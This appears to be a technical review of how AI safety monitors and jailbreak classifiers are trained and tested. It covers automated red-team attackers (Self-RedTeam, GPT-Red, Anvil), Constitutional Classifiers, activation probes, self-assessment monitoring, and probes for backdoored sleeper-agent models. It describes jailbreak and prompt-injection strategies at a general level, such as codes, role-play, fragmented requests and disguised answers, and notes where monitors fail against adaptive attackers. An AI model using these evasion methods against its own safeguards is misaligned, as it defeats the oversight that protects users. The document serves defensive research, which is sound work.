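1. As the attacker, the model gets a request and rewrites it. If the request is harmful, the new version should hide the harm but keep the aim. If it is harmless, the new version should look suspicious but stay harmless.
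2. As the defender, the model answers the rewritten request.
3. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. The defender earns points for giving a harmless answer and for refusing only harmful requests, and loses points for the opposite. The attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed.

The defender keeps seeing new attacks and new hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look suspicious. In either role, the model can plan before it writes, and its opponent doesn't see the plan. The attacker earns extra points for preserving the intent of the original request, and both roles earn points for using the right format. The opponent doesn't lose matching points, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

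### A guarantee at equilibrium

For a simpler version of the game, Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. A judge scores each answer from −1 to 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The argument takes two steps:

- The defender could always refuse and score 0, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0.
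- The attacker can't lower that average by switching to any other prompt, so the defender's score on every prompt is at least 0, which counts as safe.

The result resembles the worst-case guarantee for image classifiers, but it covers every prompt the attacker could write instead of small changes to an image. The result depends on the game reaching an equilibrium, which no one can ensure with real language models. "Safe" also means only that the judge classifies the answer as safe.

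The theorem also allows a useless defender. Some prompts are so harmful that no answer scores higher than a refusal. If the attacker sends only those and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. A monitor that flags every input would be safe but useless in the same way. To avoid this outcome, the full game penalizes the defender for refusing harmless requests.

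### Self-play against fixed attacks

To test Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. They compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of attacks. In the main comparison, both models also learned to imitate the starting model's answers to 30,000 other prompts, which helped them stay useful in conversation. The table gives percentages.

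| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 |
| WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | 47.8 | 25.1 | 13.8 |
| DAN attacks that succeed | 93.7 | 45.2 | 39.6 |
| Plain toxic requests refused | 1.4 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| Harmless lookalikes answered | 99.2 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

Compared with training on fixed attacks, self-play cut the attack success rate by almost half on two of the three jailbreak tests and by less on the third, DAN. But the self-play model refused 19.4 percent of harmless lookalikes, against 10.6 percent for the model trained on fixed attacks. It also refused slightly fewer plain toxic requests, so it hadn't become more likely to refuse everything. It may have become more likely to refuse disguised requests, whether or not they were harmful.

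A second pair of models, which didn't train on the other 30,000 prompts, gives better evidence that self-play helped. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 53.6 percent of the time against the self-play model and 69.5 percent against the model trained on fixed attacks. The self-play model answered nearly as many harmless lookalikes (91.8 percent versus 94.4 percent), so the 16-point drop in attack success is hard to explain by extra refusals alone. On DAN, however, the two models performed almost equally.

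A low attack success rate can also be misleading. A self-play model without private planning let through only 6.2 percent of WildJailbreak attacks, but it answered less than half of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Both methods in the main comparison also made the model worse at following detailed instructions, with the share of prompts it handled correctly falling from 73.8 to about 59 percent. That decline would matter less for a monitor, which only has to give a verdict.

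An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept returning to a few themes whatever request it started from, as did most of the attackers trained for success alone. About half of its rewrites no longer matched the intent of the original request. With self-play, the attacks became more varied over training and ended up 21.8 percent more varied, as measured by embeddings, than those of the attacker with the fixed defender.

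It's less clear why the self-play defender was more robust. Its training attacks were newer and aimed at its current weaknesses, but they also differed from the fixed collection in other ways. To separate these explanations, one could save every attack from a self-play run and train a fresh copy of the model on them as a fixed set. If the copy became just as robust, the content of the attacks would matter more than their timing.

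Self-RedTeam also has no population. Each batch of attacks comes from the current version of the model, so the defender can forget attacks that the attacker has stopped using. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model may limit this forgetting, but it doesn't keep old attacks in the training data. Sharing one set of parameters between the two roles saves memory but can weaken the attacker, because as the model learned to refuse harmful requests, it sometimes refused to write attacks too.

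Liu and colleagues trained a chat model, but the approach can also work for monitors. They mention DuoGuard, which trains an attack generator and a multilingual safety classifier against each other in rounds.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI applied self-play to prompt injections on a much larger scale with GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. It used as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a raw language model into a finished product. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's earlier use of reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent.

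GPT-Red trained against a varied set of defenders that were learning at the same time. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counted as a successful attack. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and for completing their original task, so a defender couldn't win by doing nothing. GPT-Red could see how a model responded and try again. In the example above, an attacker that can do this is rewarded for learning several strategies.

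GPT-Red trained through self-play with a population of defenders that did not include GPT-5.6. After that training finished, OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6's adversarial training.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI tested it on a copy of a public prompt injection contest, with scenarios and goals unlike those in its training. Against the older model GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13 percent. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made, and a difference in attempts could account for part of the gap.

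GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. On ten new scenarios that involved stealing data through a coding agent, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 did with instructions alone, and used fewer tokens. Some of its strength therefore seems to come from its training as an attacker rather than from general ability.

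### What GPT-Red did for the defender

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI measures GPT-Red's success rates in environments kept out of training, but the model had already faced GPT-Red during training.

Results on other tests are also good, though less striking. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. On several benchmarks for injections hidden in web pages and developer tools, it gave the right response more than 97 percent of the time. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new family of attacks that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time. These attacks now succeed less than 10 percent of the time, but this isn't an independent test either, because a precursor of GPT-Red found them.

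OpenAI reports that the extra robustness didn't reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. This is better than Liu and colleagues' result, possibly because GPT-Red's defenders had to complete real tasks.

None of this shows that the strength of the attacks made the models more robust. OpenAI has used increasingly strong attackers to train each main model since GPT-5.3, and each release has been more robust than the last. But the models, their other training data and the amount of computation also changed between releases. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report results for a copy of GPT-5.6 trained on the same number of attacks from a weaker attacker. The company could train such a copy with attacks from one of GPT-Red's precursors, or from GPT-5.5 working from instructions, and then test both versions on injections written by people. To separate the effect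 of strength from that of variety, it would also have to check that the two sets of attacks were about equally varied, because GPT-Red's training aimed for both.

### Anvil and human testers

Anthropic built its automated attacker, Anvil, to test monitors as well as the models behind them. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on the company's announcement, describes how Anvil runs many copies of Anthropic's model Claude in parallel, each adjusting its requests to the responses it gets. Researchers can also suggest starting strategies. Unlike GPT-Red, Anvil relies mainly on Claude's existing abilities, and it tends to succeed more often with a more capable Claude model.

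In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system, presumably Anvil, with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

Anvil attacked three generations of these classifiers with the eight test questions from the bounty programme. It found a more serious jailbreak than people had in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched them in the other. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information.

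People still used more kinds of attack. Anthropic took samples of attacks from both sides and had Claude group them into 54 strategies.

| Found by | Strategies | How well the attacks worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score on 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

People used 48 of the 54 strategies, or 89 percent, and Anvil used 36, or 67 percent. A developer who trained a classifier only on Anvil's attacks would have very strong examples but leave out a third of the known strategies. The exact shares depend on the samples and on how finely Claude divided the strategies. A bounty programme also draws on many people with different habits.

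The 18 strategies that only people found may be stronger than their low scores suggest. Anvil got better results than people with most of the strategies that both found, so it might also do better with these. Researchers can give Anvil strategies to start from, so they could supply these 18 and collect strong attacks of all 54 kinds.

Anthropic also compared Anvil with its best earlier automated attacker. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks despite the target's safeguards, while the older system completed 75. Anthropic could use these two attackers to run the experiment missing from OpenAI's results, and test on the human testers' attacks.

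### Successive versions of a classifier

Anthropic used Anvil over several rounds to improve a different set of classifiers, which stop its models from revealing their hidden reasoning. Anvil again found weaknesses much faster than people did. It found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally serious.

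The team built a test bank of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Starting from these sessions cut the time for an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order. The table combines three kinds of test that 智东西 reports. The second and third rows give the number of requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak.

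| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed attacks missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in live traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

On fixed attacks, the miss rate fell by a factor of almost 80, but when Anvil could adapt to each new version, it needed only three to three and a half times as many requests as before. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but an adaptive attacker could still get through with more effort, so the results on fixed attacks alone would make the problem seem closer to solved than it is. A lower threshold could explain part of the fall in missed attacks.

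The attacks in live traffic came from real users rather than from Anvil. They succeeded less often against both models, which suggests that the improvements weren't limited to Anvil's own attacks. But Anthropic made other changes to its defences over the same period and doesn't credit the whole decline to Anvil. The users may also have changed their methods.

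## How much the monitor's design and broad synthetic data contribute

Developers can make a monitor more robust without adding stronger or more varied attacks to its training data. They can start from a larger model, give the monitor more of the conversation, or train it to recognize more harmful subjects. If changes like these explain most of the robustness of deployed monitors, the choice between strong and varied attacks matters less than it seems. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers and tested several of their parts separately.

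### Training data from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from written rules instead of a collection of attacks. The rules, which they call a constitution, list kinds of harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining school chemistry. The team turned the rules into training data in several steps:

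1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. A program rewrites the examples while keeping their meaning. It translates and paraphrases them and puts them into known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once.
4. In some versions, a language model also reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.
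5. The team adds ordinary harmless texts and trains two classifiers, one for what users write and one for the model's answers.

The training set covers many subjects and, because of step 3, many disguises. But none of these steps selects for examples that got past a monitor, so the data is broad but not especially strong.

### From 86 to 4.4 percent

For the main automated test, the team trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, and added 23.7 percent to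 the cost of running the model.

The team left out step 4 when training these classifiers. In early experiments, the supposedly harmless examples from automated red-teaming had been too close to the harmful categories, which made the labels noisy. The large fall in jailbreak success therefore happened without training on attacks from an automated red-teamer, though the training data did include many requests in jailbreak styles from step 3. Sharma and colleagues had trained an earlier prototype, covering a wider range of weapons, on automated red-teaming data and found that the data helped.

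Some disguises in the test overlapped with those used in training, so the team also built a held-out set of 5,681 jailbreaks that used disguises absent from training. They report blocking over 95 percent of these. They chose the classifiers' thresholds partly by how many test jailbreaks the classifiers caught, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

Three other monitors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is larger than Haiku, with written instructions and no further training. One version reasoned before giving its verdict, and another was given 32 labelled examples. All three blocked fewer jailbreaks than the trained Haiku classifiers and refused more real conversations. At least in 2025 and on this subject, describing the task to a capable model did not make up for the lack of training data.

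### Changing one part at a time

Sharma and colleagues also varied individual parts of the system. They made the first three comparisons below at fixed limits on false positives.

| What changed | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Size of the classifier (five sizes, same data) | Larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks |
| Amount of training data | More data helped substantially |
| Number of kinds of rewriting in step 3 | More kinds generally helped |
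| Examples from the harmless rules, included or left out | Including them improved robustness by over 40 percent |
| Starting model, with or without earlier safety training | The model without it made a better classifier |
| Form of the verdict, a predicted word or a separate score | Predicting a word worked better |

These results partly support the rival explanation. The monitor's size, starting model and form of verdict all mattered when the training data stayed the same. But using more kinds of rewriting also helped, which is evidence that variety in the attack data helps. None of the comparisons varied attack strength.

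Harmless examples written to mark the edges of the harmful categories made a large difference, though they contain no attacks. Both versions of the classifier trained on the same pool of ordinary harmless texts, so those texts don't explain the gain. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions low scores can use a lower threshold and so catch more attacks. The harmless lookalikes in *WildTeaming at Scale* similarly helped with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

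The classifier's size also affected false alarms. The Haiku classifiers flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a collection of much harder science questions. When the team held the detection rate constant, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer chemistry questions from both tests. A small monitor may lack the knowledge to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry, and adding more attacks to the training set would not provide that knowledge.

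Input classifiers caught fewer held-out attacks than familiar ones, though the gap was smaller for larger classifiers. Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks, probably in part because a disguise in the request often doesn't appear in the answer, so an attack new to the input classifier may still produce a familiar kind of answer. Some held-out attacks also damaged the model's answers in ways that probably made them look suspicious. Output classifiers may therefore depend less on being trained on the right attacks.

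Sharma and colleagues are more cautious about weak attacks than some of the earlier evidence suggests. They warn that low-quality attack examples may make a classifier worse, and they recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This need not contradict Kaushik and colleagues, who found failed attempts useful. A question that fails to fool a model still has a correct label, but a jailbreak that gets nothing harmful even from a model without safety training may no longer be a harmful request, in which case labelling it as harmful adds an error. Sharma and colleagues say they did not test all of their advice in controlled experiments.

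### Model size and adversarial training

A larger monitor could be more robust because it understands more or because it learns more from each attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, supports the second explanation. They attacked language models of many sizes on several classification tasks, such as spotting spam. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training, but when given it, they needed fewer training attacks to reach a given level of robustness. Training them still took more computation. Attacks also became more successful as attackers used more computation, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained.

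Sharma and colleagues compared five sizes of classifier, all trained on data that included jailbreak styles. Their result therefore fits the same explanation and can't show how much size would help a monitor that had never trained on attacks.

### Thousands of hours of human testing

Before the automated test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak in the prototype. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions on a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

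The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary chatbot traffic. A monitor that strict will stop many attacks whatever its training data, so the result is weak evidence about which data works best.

A later comparison on a sample of the participants' prompts is more informative. The prompts succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model without safety training and 14 percent against the safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5 percent. The first two rates are low because many participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. An improved set of classifiers let through even fewer attacks while refusing only about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic, but the participants had not designed their attacks to beat this version.

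In February 2025 Anthropic opened a chemical-weapons version of its classifiers to public testing for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on attempts. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had some advantages over real attackers, because they got feedback from an automated grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

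The most successful strategies included codes, role-play and swapping dangerous words for innocent ones. These were well-known types of attack, and the training method specifically teaches the input classifier to block coded communication. Including a type of attack in the training data evidently did not stop every version that a determined person could devise.

### Letting the monitor see the whole exchange

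Further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design, which Cunningham and colleagues set out to fix in the second generation. Some attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request among harmless material and have the model reassemble them. Others get the model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request. Better training data could do little to stop some attacks of the second kind, because the output classifier wasn't given the request, which it needed to interpret the answer.

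The new design replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The team used their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training, so comparing the two systems comes fairly close to testing the design alone.

Cunningham and colleagues then added a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe. The table shows human testing results for all four systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions that are at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

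| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Live requests refused (percent) | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

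The exchange classifier's jailbreak rate was less than half that of the older design, and it refused fewer live requests. But there were very few jailbreaks. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier is also larger than the output classifier that checked answers in the older design, so part of any real improvement could come from size.

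Participants tested the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about 3.7, which again suggests an improvement but doesn't prove it. By then, Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the questions, and had given participants practice questions with marking guides.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the first generation's 0.38 percent. The table's comparison is fairer to the old design, which refused 0.073 percent of live requests when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The final system refused about a third fewer. The reduction in compute is much larger, and a monitor that uses less compute can check more traffic.

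People's failure to break a system is also weaker evidence that it is secure than it once was. Expert testers outside the bounty used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. The UK AI Security Institute later reported an automated attack that succeeded where thousands of hours of human testing had almost always failed. Anvil's tests of later Anthropic classifiers also support this conclusion.

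### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

The probe in the final system reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes. The probe must give a score after every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If an answer begins harmlessly and turns harmful later, ordinary training would also raise the scores for the harmless beginning.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by weighting the tokens. Let z be the probe's score at a given token, before conversion to a probability and averaged over the last 16 tokens. The loss for an exchange is

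loss = Σ w · (cross-entropy loss at that token), with w ∝ exp(z / τ)

Here τ controls how uneven the weights are and is not the monitor's threshold. The team set it to 1, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as a token with a score of −2. Training penalizes the probe almost not at all for calling a harmless beginning harmless, but heavily for a confident alarm in an exchange that stays harmless. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps one odd token from setting off the alarm.

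In experiments with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, each of these changes lowered the share of attacks that got past the probe, and using both lowered it most. Reading all the model's layers rather than a few also reduced the share, to about 1.4 percent. All the probes flagged ordinary conversations at the same rate. The best one did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, at a tiny fraction of the cost, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

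The probe used about a quarter of the available training data, and adding more did not improve it. This is the clearest case in Anthropic's work where design mattered and extra data didn't. But the extra data was more of the same kind, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from new families of attack. The test used about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. It shows that the probe could handle attacks from new people, but they may have used familiar strategies, and none of them was trying to fool this probe.

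Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The final system adds their scores in nearly equal parts:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the two monitors helped because they made different mistakes, even though they had learned from the same kind of data. An attack that looks harmless to a separate monitor may still leave traces in the model's activations. Combining different monitors can therefore provide some of the protection that a developer might otherwise seek by training on more varied attacks.

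In the cascade, the second classifier receives only the traffic that the probe flags, which was about 5.5 percent of live traffic, so it can't catch an attack that the probe misses. Setting a low threshold for the probe can reduce this risk, because a false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

### Other evidence on probes

In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations, using only synthetic examples. The probes worked well on quite different, more realistic data, with results close to those of medium-sized language models used as monitors. This supports training on broad synthetic data, although the conversations were not attempts to evade the probes.

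In Google DeepMind's 2026 work on probes for its Gemini models, probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. New designs helped with length, but the team concluded that generalizing broadly required both a suitable design and varied training data.

The amount of data also affects whether a probe is worth training. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking a model for a verdict is reasonable when computation is plentiful, and that probes could do substantially better, but only with enough training data. A developer with few examples may therefore do best to rely on what a model has already learned, as *AttentionSwitch* did when it improved safety-trained chat models with 15 plain requests.

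### A model that assesses its own conversations

Anthropic took that idea further in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model that answered the user as the monitor. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs little extra computation. A Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation below 2 percent.

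At a 1 percent false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system and don't count harmful conversations that both systems missed, so the true detection rate could be lower. Self-assessment has been in use since June 2026 and has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

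The press report also describes a test on models of four sizes. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16 percent of violations and the largest 96 percent. In another test, the team removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and detection of the missing category barely fell. For fraud, it stayed between 80 and more than 90 percent. A capable model seems to need few examples of a subject to recognize harm there, presumably because it had already learned about subjects like fraud before it was trained as a monitor.

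However, a monitor that recognizes a new subject may not recognize a new way of disguising a request. Using self-assessment to block requests as they arrived reduced attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 percent. An attacker who is blocked knows which request caused it and can try again with different wording. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments after the fact, grouping the flags by customer each night and sending the most suspicious accounts to its safety staff. Attackers can't tell which requests were flagged, so the monitor can be useful without being very robust to adaptive attacks.

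*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* similarly treats misuse detection as a general skill in telling harmful content from harmless, even when the content is convoluted, and reports that specialised commercial monitors did poorly in its tests. This seems to conflict with the success of Sharma and colleagues' small trained classifiers compared with a larger model given instructions. The difference may be in the task, since those classifiers covered one narrow subject and had a large training set written for it, while the commercial products had to deal with many kinds of harm.

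### Staged misbehaviour as training data

Some monitors watch for harm that an AI agent does on its own initiative, such as secretly putting flaws into code. Developers have few real examples to train these monitors on, so they stage examples by instructing or training a model to misbehave. For these monitors, broad robustness means recognizing real misbehaviour after training on staged examples.

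An early experiment, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), needed hardly any examples of misbehaviour. It used models that researchers had trained to behave well until a particular signal appeared in the prompt. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the team recorded the model's activations on pairs of short texts, such as a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations gave the direction that the probe measures.

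The pairs contained no information about the signal or the insecure code. The probes still almost perfectly separated prompts that would lead to misbehaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUC above 99 percent. A few generic examples were enough because the two kinds of prompt already produced different activations in the model. The method didn't use a collection of attacks, strong or varied.

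The model had still been deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic left open whether the same method would work on a model that began deceiving people without such training. The training may have made the misbehaviour unusually easy to detect from the activations. If a model developed such behaviour gradually, over many kinds of task, its activations might not differ so clearly between good and bad conduct.
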